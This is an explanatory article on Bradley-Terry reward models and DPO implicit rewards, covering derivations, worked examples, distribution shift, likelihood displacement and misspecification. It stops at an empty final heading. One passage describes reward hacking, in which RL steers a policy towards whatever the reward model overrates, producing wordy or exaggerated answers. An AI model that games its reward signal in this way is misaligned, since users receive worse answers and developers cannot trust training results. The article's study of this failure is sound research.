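# Bradley-Terry reward models and implicit DPO rewards: which generalises better to unfamiliar data?

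## What does the Bradley-Terry objective train a reward model to do?

A reward model takes a prompt and a language model's response to it and returns a single number, which should be higher for responses people would prefer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and to pick the best of several candidate answers. Most reward models learn from comparisons in which a person or another AI system chose between two responses to the same prompt. The usual training objective is based on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests.

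There are two common ways to compute the score. An explicit reward model is a language model with an extra output that produces it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on the comparisons, and its implicit reward comes from the probabilities the trained model gives to a response. Both kinds can learn from the same data with the same loss function. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, left open how well DPO models would generalise to unfamiliar data compared with models trained on an explicit reward. Researchers have been measuring the difference since.

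### Learning from preferences

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This training alone does not make it a good assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further on instructions and preferences, answers in two sentences and stops.

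Part of that further training is imitating good answers that people have written. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that imitation is not enough because written answers are expensive and there is no single correct answer for qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

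A preference pair records one such comparison. It consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Liu and colleagues take their pairs from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. In one pair, someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, so it is the chosen response.

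Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns many such pairs into a better model in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference pairs and fit a reward model to them. Finally they let the language model, now called the policy, generate responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In the last step the policy usually maximises

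average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

where the reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this step, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and beta (β) sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy back. The reward model is the only part of this formula that carries any information about what people like.

### From a probability to a loss

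Bradley and Terry gave each competitor a positive strength and set the probability that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Reward modelling treats responses as the competitors and writes each strength as exp(r), where the reward r may be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) then gives

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

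Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half.

To fit a reward model, developers look for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability of the whole dataset is a product over its pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximisation into the minimisation of a loss. For one pair the loss is

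loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a reward model gives the chosen response a reward of 1.2 and the rejected response 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model assigns a probability of 0.69 to the choice the person made. The loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference has size 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, and a training step pushes the chosen reward up and the rejected reward down with this weight.

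If the two scores were swapped, so that the rejected response scored 1.2, the loss would be 1.17 and the weight 0.69. If the chosen response scored 3 points higher than the rejected one, both would be about 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong or barely right. But the weight never reaches zero, so the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart, even when the model can rank every pair correctly. Lambert notes that developers most commonly make only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

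The derivation does not depend on how r is computed. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, stress that explicit and implicit reward models can share the data, the loss and even the initial language model. If two models that share all three rank unfamiliar responses differently, the cause must be how each computes its reward, or training settings such as the learning rate.

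### Inside an explicit reward model

A language model has two parts. The larger part, often called the backbone, converts a sequence of tokens into a hidden representation, which is a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. This list has 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3, according to Liu and colleagues. A final matrix then turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next-token probabilities.

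To build an explicit reward model, developers remove that final matrix and put a linear head in its place: one weight for each number in the hidden representation. The reward is the weighted sum,

r(prompt, response) = u · h(prompt, response)

with u for the weights and h for the hidden representation. In Lambert's implementation h comes from the last real token, usually the marker that ends the sequence. A language model reads from left to right, so this is the one position at which the representation can take in the whole prompt and the whole response.

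With this reward, the loss depends on u · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)), the difference between the two rewards. As Liu and colleagues point out, fitting u therefore amounts to logistic regression on differences between hidden representations. Training adjusts u towards a direction along which chosen responses tend to lie further out than rejected ones. Two responses with nearly the same representation will get nearly the same reward, even if they have few words in common. Developers usually train the backbone along with the head, so the representations also shift to make chosen and rejected responses easier to separate.

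Much of the literature calls this design a classifier or sequence-classifier reward model. That name makes it easy to confuse with an outcome reward model, which, as Lambert explains, learns from single responses marked correct or incorrect and typically makes a prediction at every token. A model trained with the pairwise loss is still a Bradley-Terry model, even if the chosen response in each pair is a correct solution and the rejected one is incorrect.

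### Only differences count

Adding 100 to both rewards in the worked example raises the scores to 101.2 and 100.4, but their difference is still 0.8, so the probability, loss and gradient weight don't change. The same holds for adding any quantity c(prompt) that depends only on the prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and the extra term cancels. Preference pairs can therefore train a reward model to compare responses to one prompt, but they don't determine how high the scores for that prompt should be overall. If an answer to a cooking question scores 1.2 and an answer to a legal question scores 3.0, the scores are no reason to think the legal answer is better.

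For RLHF this does little harm. Choosing the best of several responses to a prompt gives the same winner with or without the extra term, c(prompt). In the formula with the KL penalty, c(prompt) changes the average reward of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same too. The derivation of DPO directly uses the freedom to add such a term.

The gap arises because people usually collect comparisons between responses to a single prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, observe that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require this. When they had simulated annotators compare responses across prompts, the resulting reward models did better, especially where responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. Two samples from the same language model are often hard to tell apart. In one of their calculations,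 where the spread in quality is about as large as the annotators' noise, only about 67.5% of same-prompt labels are correct.

### What ranking needs from the model

Sun and colleagues also ask why a method for ranking players should work on text. Public chatbot arenas, where language models compete for people's votes, resemble a sports league because each model competes many times. In the data they cite, 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. In reward modelling, a response usually appears in only one comparison, so N responses provide N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores requires on the order of N log N. The method still works because a reward model learns one function from features of the text to a score, so each comparison also helps it score responses with similar features.

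Sun and colleagues prove that, for neural networks that work on fixed text features, the learned reward differences approach the true ones as the data grow, provided that the true reward varies smoothly and few pairs have a response that is almost certain to be preferred. Their proof bounds the average error over comparisons drawn in the same way as the training data, so it gives no guarantee for comparisons drawn differently.

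They then list what we assume about people when we apply the Bradley-Terry formula to their choices. Each response has a fixed true utility for its prompt. Each annotator perceives the two utilities with some personal bias and picks whichever looks higher. Across annotators, the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. The sigmoid comes only from this last assumption. A normal distribution would instead give the formula Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

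Ranking responses doesn't require the logistic assumption. To find the better response, the learned reward only has to put responses in the same order as the true reward, a property that Sun and colleagues call order consistency. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward has this property. Multiplying the rewards in the worked example by ten raises the predicted probability from 0.69 to more than 0.999 but leaves the order unchanged. By their analysis, it is enough for annotators to choose correctly more often than not, and to do so more reliably the larger the true difference. Ranking does, however, require a consistent order to exist. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores will fit, under Bradley-Terry or any other rule that gives each response one number.

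When a developer samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, only the order of the rewards matters. In reinforcement learning, their scale matters too, because training balances average reward against the KL penalty. Stretching the scale therefore changes the resulting policy even if every pair stays in the right order.

Since order consistency is a weaker requirement, other objectives can meet it. Sun and colleagues tried a simple one. They labelled every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0, trained a binary classifier on single responses, and used its raw output as the reward. They compared this with the Bradley-Terry loss in more than 12,000 runs, using six base language models and two Anthropic datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models replaced human annotators, and each trained model had to pick the best of 500 responses. The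 classifiers did better overall and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose towards 38%, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

The simulated annotators made errors according to a sigmoid of the true difference, as Bradley-Terry assumes, so the classifiers' lead did not come from data that broke the model's assumptions. But the learners were small networks and decision trees trained on frozen text features, so it is less clear that the result carries over to reward models in which the whole language model is trained. Bradley-Terry looks like a sound default with some rivals, and most research comparing explicit with implicit rewards uses it for both.

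### Measuring generalisation

The standard measure is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half correct. Random guessing gives 50%. Ranking accuracy doesn't depend on the reward margin, the size of the difference between the two rewards, so a pair scored 1.2 to 0.4 counts as much as one scored 9 to 0.4.

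Reward models often can't reach 100% accuracy on a test set. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) put the ceiling on some older test sets at 60 to 70%, because the annotators disagreed with one another. For RewardBench, the benchmark they introduced in that paper, they looked for pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug in the rejected code. So an accuracy of 68% can be close to the best possible on one test set and poor on another.

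Test data are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, even if the model hasn't seen those particular pairs. They are out-of-distribution when the prompts, the responses or both differ in kind from those in training. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, separate changes in the prompts from changes in the responses, while Razin and colleagues separate changes of wording from changes of task. Several of their tests start from UltraFeedback, a large general-chat dataset with AI-labelled preferences.

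| Shift | What differs at test time | Example | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt shift | The source of the prompts | Training on summaries of Reddit posts, testing on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | Lin and colleagues |
| Response shift | The models that wrote the responses | UltraFeedback prompts with new responses from LLaMA3-8B models | Lin and colleagues |
| Token-level shift | The wording, with the meaning kept | UltraFeedback test responses paraphrased, or translated into French or Spanish | Razin and colleagues |
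| Domain shift | The kind of task | Training on UltraFeedback, testing on mathematics and code | Razin and colleagues |

These categories overlap. A paraphrased response is also a response from a different writer, and moving from chat to mathematics changes both prompts and responses. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses another scheme, with four scenarios defined by the prompt space and the response space. The category of a shift also depends on the training set as much as on the test set. When Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics instead of chat, RewardBench's mathematics problems became a token-level shift and UltraFeedback became the foreign domain. Two papers that both report "out-of-distribution accuracy" may therefore have measured different things.

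### Why unfamiliar responses are unavoidable

A reward model may face a response shift before RLHF has changed the policy, because the responses in a preference dataset often come from language models other than the one being trained. The shift then grows during training, because the last step of RLHF is meant to change what the policy writes. The KL penalty limits this change, but the policy has to change somewhat to improve. Liu and colleagues point out that an improved policy may favour responses that were rare or absent in the preference data, so a reward model that is accurate on the old responses may not be accurate on the new ones.

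Selecting responses by their reward makes the problem worse. If 100 responses are equally good and the reward model's errors are random and normally distributed, the response with the highest reward is the one with the largest positive error, which averages about 2.5 standard deviations. Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection, so it steers the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. This is called reward hacking or over-optimisation, and Liu and colleagues mention repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated answers as typical results.

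*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry reward models as the standard choice and links their failures to policies that drift away from the training data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) similarly argues that a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Its method feeds the policy's hidden representations into the reward model so that the reward model adapts to those changes.

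*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on a training recipe for reasoning models, found that larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, handled unfamiliar responses from the policy better. Prompts that were unfamiliar to the reward model often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. The RLHF prompts therefore came from the reward model's preference dataset, with mathematics and competitive programming left out. In early experiments, including the mathematics prompts had lowered the score on the AIME25 mathematics benchmark by 2%. Reusing familiar prompts removes the prompt shift but not the response shift, because the responses have to come from the policy.

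## How does DPO turn a language model into a reward model?

In ordinary RLHF, developers fit a reward model and then search for the policy that does best on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* starts from a formula that gives the best policy for any reward function. The formula can also be rearranged to give the reward function for which a given policy is best. DPO adjusts the policy until this reward function fits the preference pairs. Developers don't need a separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training.

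DPO spread quickly. Lambert lists Zephyr-β (released in October 2023), Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant. Anyone with a DPO-trained model and its reference model can use the two together to score responses.

### The best policy for a given reward

The derivation begins with the objective from the last step of RLHF, average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model). Take a single prompt, and write policy(y) and reference(y) for the probabilities that the two models give to a response y. The KL divergence is the average of log(policy(y) / reference(y)) over the responses that the policy writes. Both parts of the objective are then averages over the same responses, so the policy has to maximise the average of

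r(y) − β log(policy(y) / reference(y))

Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the average of

log(policy(y) / reference(y)) − r(y)/β = log( policy(y) / (reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) )

The denominator on the right looks like a probability distribution over responses, except that its values don't sum to one. Call their sum Z(prompt). Dividing by it gives a proper distribution,

best policy(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z(prompt)

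and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(policy, best policy) − log Z(prompt). The policy has no influence on Z(prompt). A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the minimum lies exactly at this best policy.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and their rewards are 0.1 and 0. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies A's probability by exp(0.1/0.1) = 2.72 and B's by exp(0) = 1. The products, 0.54 and 0.80, sum to Z = 1.34. Dividing each by Z gives the best policy's probabilities, 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B. With β = 1, the same rewards would raise A's probability only to 0.22.

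Nobody can compute Z for real prompts, because it is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10^450 possible responses of 100 tokens.

### From the policy back to the reward

Taking the logarithm of the formula for the best policy and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(best policy(y) / reference(y)) + β log Z(prompt)

The term with Z is still impossible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels within a preference pair. In the example, the first part of the formula gives 0.07 for A and −0.03 for B. Both values are 0.03 below the true rewards, but their difference is still 0.1.

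The remaining term, β log(policy(y) / reference(y)), is the implicit reward. The paper proves that leaving out the Z term doesn't limit which preferences the reward can represent. If the reference model gives every response a probability above zero, any reward function can be written in this form after a shift that depends only on the prompt, and only one such shift works. The theorem covers what the formula can express, so a model trained with DPO on a limited set of pairs may still learn a different reward than an explicit reward model would.

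Because of the shift, the implicit reward can't be positive for every response to a prompt. The policy's probabilities have to sum to one, so some responses can gain probability only if others lose it. An explicit reward model doesn't have this constraint and could give every response a score above 100.

### The DPO loss

Putting the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), gives the loss that DPO minimises:

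loss = −log σ( β log(policy(chosen) / reference(chosen)) − β log(policy(rejected) / reference(rejected)) )

Only the formula for r has changed. The model being trained is now the policy, and by the derivation it is also the best policy for the reward it defines.

Take β = 0.1 and a pair in which the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −45 and the rejected response −48. After some training, the policy's values are −42 and −50. The rewards are

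chosen: 0.1 × (−42 + 45) = 0.3

rejected: 0.1 × (−50 + 48) = −0.2

The difference is 0.5, so the model assigns a probability of σ(0.5) = 0.62 to the recorded choice, and the loss is 0.47. The policy is now about 20 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen response and about a seventh as likely to write the rejected one, though it will still almost never write either response word for word.

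The gradient of the loss pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, both with weight β × σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)), which is 0.038 here. As in an explicit reward model, the weight is largest for pairs that the current rewards put in the wrong order. *Direct Preference Optimization* also reports a simpler baseline that omits this weight. On summaries of Reddit posts, the model trained this way repeated the word "when" over and over.

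### What the reference model and beta do

In the original DPO recipe, the reference model is the instruction-tuned model that wrote the responses in the preference pairs. Developers often use a public dataset written by other models instead. If those models aren't available, the DPO paper recommends training a model to imitate the chosen responses and using it as the reference, so that the responses are closer to what the reference model would write.

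*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes DPO as learning how the policy should deviate from its starting point. A response can therefore have a high implicit reward and still be improbable. Suppose the chosen response is long and unusual, with a log-probability of −60 under the reference model, and the rejected one is short, with −20. If training changes these to −55 and −22, the rewards at β = 0.1 are 0.5 and −0.2. The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, but the policy's log-probability alone would reverse the ranking, because the policy is still far more likely to write the rejected response.

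In the RLHF objective, β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and in the implicit reward it converts changes in log-probability into reward. Assigning a probability of 0.62 to the recorded choice requires a reward difference of 0.5 between the two responses. Their changes in log-probability must then differ by 1 if β = 0.5, by 5 if β = 0.1, and by 50 if β = 0.01. A small β therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference model before the loss flattens out.

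Researchers use quite different values of β. *Direct Preference Optimization* used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. Lin and colleagues used 0.03 in their comparison with explicit reward models. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) used 0.01. Lambert notes that the best value depends on the model and the data.

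After training, beta no longer affects the ranking, because it only scales the rewards. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) therefore leave it out in *RewardBench* and compare the two log-ratios directly. The value used during training still affects which policy the training produces.

### A sum over tokens

A language model computes the probability of a response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the implicit reward is also a sum:

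implicit reward = sum over all tokens of β log( policy(token | text so far) / reference(token | text so far) )

Each token adds to the implicit reward if training has made it more probable in its context, and subtracts if training has made it less probable. In an explicit reward model, earlier tokens affect the reward only through the last token's hidden representation.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that the terms of this sum can serve as rewards for individual tokens. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Reddit summaries, where the preference labels apply only to whole summaries. In one test post, the writer had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed a correct summary to say the offer was $250,000 for a management position. The token rewards identified the false salary and position, while the other tokens kept similar values.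 The paper presents this as a qualitative illustration, so it doesn't show how often the rewards locate an error.

Because the terms add up, small changes can matter in a long response. If training raises the log-probability of each of 500 tokens by just 0.01, the reward at β = 0.1 rises by 0.5, as much as the margin in the worked example.

Scoring a response with the formula also requires running both the policy and the reference model on it. During training, developers can run the reference model over the dataset once and store its log-probabilities, which Lambert says cuts peak memory use by half. New responses have no stored values, so scoring them still requires the reference model. A published DPO model is therefore of little use as a reward model if its reference model is missing, and RewardBench includes DPO models only when the reference is available.

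Before training, the policy and the reference model are usually the same model. Every probability ratio between them is then 1 and every reward is 0, so every pair is a tie and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. This is true even if the language model already gives good answers much higher probabilities than bad ones, because the reward measures only how the policy's probabilities differ from the reference model's. An untrained explicit reward model does give different responses different scores, but those scores are meaningless because they come from a new linear head that hasn't been trained.

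### When the chosen response becomes less probable

The DPO loss depends only on the reward margin, so it can fall without the chosen response becoming more probable. In the worked example, suppose the chosen response's log-probability had instead fallen from −45 to −47 and the rejected response's from −48 to −55. The rewards would be −0.2 and −0.7. Their difference would still be 0.5 and the loss 0.47, but the policy would be only about a seventh as likely to write the chosen response as before.

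During DPO training, the loss can fall while the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls too. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is common in practice, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports it on test data as well as training data. The lost probability has to go to other responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* calls the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

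DPO can make the preferred response less likely, shifting probability to responses with a similar meaning or an opposite one. "Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" reports both effects in a very small experiment. Each model was trained on a single prompt asking whether it agreed with a statement, with one-word responses. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of it went to other spellings of the same word. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In a more realistic test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on pairs in which the chosen response refused an unsafe request. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

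Displacement does not harm the ranking of the training pair itself, because the chosen response still has the higher reward, but it can distort how the model scores other responses. In the OLMo-1B experiment, "Yes" gained probability and "No" lost it. The formula therefore gives "Yes" a positive implicit reward and "No" a negative one, so the model ranks "Yes" above "No", the answer that the training data marked as chosen. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) makes the related point that two policies can improve equally on the DPO objective while redistributing probability in very different ways. The implicit rewards of two such policies would agree on the training pairs but could disagree widely elsewhere.

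Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues offer one explanation for why the implicit rewards of chosen responses can fall during DPO training. The implicit reward, averaged over responses written by the reference model, is exactly −β × KL(reference model, policy), which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. Developers often train the reference model to imitate the chosen responses, and in that case the average reward of responses like these has to fall. When the researchers skipped the imitation step, the rewards of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

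This can't be the whole explanation, since Razin, Malladi and colleagues also found displacement in models that had skipped that step. They trace it to pairs whose two responses have similar hidden representations, so that lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one. They score each pair by summing the hidden representations at all positions of each response, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. Removing the highest-scoring pairs prevented the fall in refusals more effectively than adding an imitation term to the loss.

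Pipano and colleagues find a further cause in the KL penalty. They prove that the DPO loss would be the same if the penalty covered only the responses in the dataset. Under that weaker penalty, the best policy gives each response in the dataset at most 37% of its original probability, provided that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. Most datasets have only two responses per prompt, so this condition nearly always holds. The 37% bound applies to the best policy under the weaker penalty, so it isn't enough by itself to predict what will happen in a training run.

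Their experiments suggest that the problem builds up over time. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four passes over the data. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. Summary quality also fell. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the starting model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, but only 34.7% after four. A modified loss, which strengthens the penalty on a response as its probability falls, reduced the share of responses that kept losing probability from 99.63% to 4.21% and kept the win rate at 51.0% after four passes. The win rates come from a single model and dataset, but they are a reason to keep DPO training short.

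### The two models side by side

As Razin, Lin and colleagues stress, the two models can share everything in the first three rows of this table. They differ in the other rows.

| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Preference pairs | The same preference pairs |
| Loss | −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) | The same loss |
| Starting point | A language model | The same language model |
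| Formula for the reward | u · h(prompt, response) | β log(policy(response) / reference(response)) |
| Change to the language model | A linear head replaces the final matrix | None |
| How the response enters the formula | Through the hidden representation at its last token | Through the probability of each of its tokens |
| Rewards before training | Arbitrary | Zero for every response |
| Overall level of the scores for a prompt | Free | Fixed, because probabilities sum to one |
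| Models needed to score a response | One | Two |
| Can it also write responses? | No | Yes |

Although the two models share the first three rows, researchers may train them differently. Lin and colleagues trained their explicit reward models for one pass over the data with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and their DPO models for two passes with a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶. They chose these settings by a search, which is sensible because a learning rate that suits one formula can be poor for the other.

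DPO can raise the implicit reward of a response only by making the policy more likely to write it. An explicit reward model can learn to score a correct proof highly without becoming any more likely to produce one.

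## When do the two approaches stop being equivalent?

*Direct Preference Optimization* proves that RLHF and DPO lead to the same policy under conditions that real training never fully meets. Later papers drop these conditions one at a time and determine which method does better.

### What the equivalence result covers

Adding the right term, one that depends only on the prompt, turns any reward function into an implicit reward without changing the best policy. If an explicit reward model and a DPO model both reach the lowest possible Bradley-Terry loss on the same data, their rewards differ only by such a term. Reinforcement learning on the explicit reward then produces the same policy as DPO.

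The two approaches are equivalent only if the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses and the explicit reward model can represent any function. The reference model must also give every response a probability above zero, both methods must reach the exact optimum, and the dataset must contain enough comparisons to determine the reward of every response.

The two methods agree with each other even if people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula, because both fit that formula to the same choices. But their shared answer is right only if the choices do follow it.

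The condition on data matters most for generalisation. If a dataset compares responses A and B but never includes C, an unrestricted reward model can give C any score without changing its loss, and an unrestricted policy can give C almost any share of the probability. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which method ranks C better. In real models, training on A and B also affects how C is scored, because the models have limited parameters and each training step changes many scores at once.

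### A policy class that cannot express the reward

A language model has billions of parameters, but far fewer than there are possible responses. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025), when no policy the model can represent matches the true reward, DPO finds the implicit reward whose predicted choice probabilities come closest to the true ones. Pairs that appear more often in the dataset count for more.

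In one example, a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so it gives each response a probability of one third. With β = 1, the implicit rewards are θ, −θ and 0, plus a shared constant. C's implicit reward always lies between those of A and B, so no value of θ ranks the responses in the true order, B, A, C.

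Now suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. The true difference is 1, and DPO matches it by setting θ close to 1. This also makes A look 2 points better than B, although it is actually 1 point worse. The policy gives A a probability of 0.67, B 0.09 and C 0.24, and its average true reward falls from 2 to 1.85. More data of the same kind would not help, since the example already assumes unlimited comparisons that follow Bradley-Terry exactly.

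An explicit reward model that can score each response separately would learn all three values, as long as some comparisons include B. Reinforcement learning with the same one-parameter policy would then produce a negative θ, making B more likely. If the dataset compared all three pairs equally often, DPO would also produce a negative θ, but it would still rank C above A.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the rewards during training. These variables can account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express, but they may vary only in ways that leave the RLHF solution unchanged, to a first approximation. In the example, they can add 2.5 to both A and B and 1 to C. All three rewards then fit with θ = −0.5, which moves the policy in the right direction. In the paper's experiments with language models, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better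 than DPO did.

The example favours the explicit reward model because it gives that model more freedom than the policy. An explicit reward model with one badly chosen parameter could fail in the same way. Which method does better therefore depends on which model class is too restricted to contain the right solution.

### Which class falls short

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analyse the combinations. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and judge a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty. They also consider online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new responses during training and annotators compare them.

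| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the best policy** | RLHF and DPO both find the best policy | DPO finds the best policy; RLHF can do worse |
| **Policy class does not contain it** | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO and online DPO can do worse | Either can win |

When only the policy class is too weak, RLHF learns the true reward exactly and then picks the best policy available. DPO picks the policy whose implicit reward best fits the comparisons, which can be a different policy, as the three-response example shows. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO, which collects fresh comparisons during training, does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling method designed to bring its objective close to RLHF's.

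When only the reward class is too weak to represent the true reward, RLHF optimises the wrong reward, while DPO can still fit the right policy. When the reward and policy classes are both too weak but can express the same reward differences, RLHF and DPO reach equally good policies, and online DPO can beat both. If one class is larger than the other, either method can do better, even the one with the smaller class.

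For language models, Shi and colleagues argue that the policy class is more likely than the reward model class to be too limited. An explicit reward model only has to score finished responses. A policy writes one token at a time, and the right probability for the first token depends on the reward of every possible continuation and on how likely the reference model is to write it. The policy must therefore learn a more complicated function. Other researchers have directly tested a similar claim, that writing good answers is harder than checking them.

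They tested these cases with GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, and used an existing harmlessness reward model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last layer and linear head. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, and lost when the reward model was weak, whether or not the policy was weak too. These results support the reasoning behind the table. But in the runs with a strong reward model, RLHF used the true reward, so the experiment doesn't show how often a reward model trained on preference pairs is good enough to belong in the left-hand column.

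### Limited data and a sparse reward

The second half of the same paper assumes that both classes can express the truth and limits the data instead. A response consists of two tokens, each with d numerical features. The true reward is sparse, meaning that it depends on only k of the first token's features, with k much smaller than d, plus one feature of the full response.

An explicit reward model can use the sparsity because only k of the weights it needs for the first token are nonzero. The DPO policy's probability for the first token also depends on the rewards that might follow, averaged over the second tokens the reference model would write. That average generally depends on all d features, so the policy can't use the sparsity and has to estimate d weights.

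Shi and colleagues measure the average squared error in the reward differences after training on n pairs. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, they prove these rates:

| Reward | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Allow at most k nonzero weights | At most k log d / n |
| Explicit | Penalise the total size of the weights | At most √(k log d / n) |
| Implicit | Any method | At least d / n, once n is on the order of d² |

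How many fewer pairs the explicit reward needs depends on how sparse it is. In LLaMA 7B, the hidden representation has length d = 4,096. With k = 20, k log d is about 166, so the explicit reward needs roughly 25 times fewer pairs for the same error. Earlier work cited in the paper found that good reward models on frozen features could use only 4.2 to 7.5% of the weights. At 5%, k is 205 and k log d is about 1,700, so the reduction is only a factor of 2.4.

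The proven advantage also depends on the first method in the table, which in general requires searching through combinations of features. The second method is practical to compute, but its guarantee improves only with the square root of n. Once n reaches d², where the lower bound for DPO applies, this guarantee is weaker than d / n. Another theorem extends the comparison to the trained policies, again for the two-token task.

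Razin and colleagues object that the result requires nonstandard reward models and an estimation method tailored to a particular true reward. An ordinary explicit reward model has one linear head at the last token, whereas the model in the proof adds up contributions from every token position, each with its own weights. Ordinary training with the Bradley-Terry loss also doesn't limit the number of nonzero weights. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their estimators are tailored to the task, but they maintain that a policy must always learn the more complex function. They also note that the difference in data requirements disappears in a simpler linear model where the policy chooses a whole response in one step.

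The objection is a good reason not to read the rates as predictions for real reward models. It doesn't apply to a second GPT-2 experiment, in which the explicit reward model had an ordinary linear head. Shi and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 1,000 to 9,000 safety-related preference pairs, once with labels for the better response and once with labels for the safer one. With fewer pairs, the explicit reward model did better with both sets of labels. But both kinds of model used the same training settings, which may have suited one better than the other, and the experiment didn't test whether sparsity explained the difference.

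### How sample size and beta change the comparison

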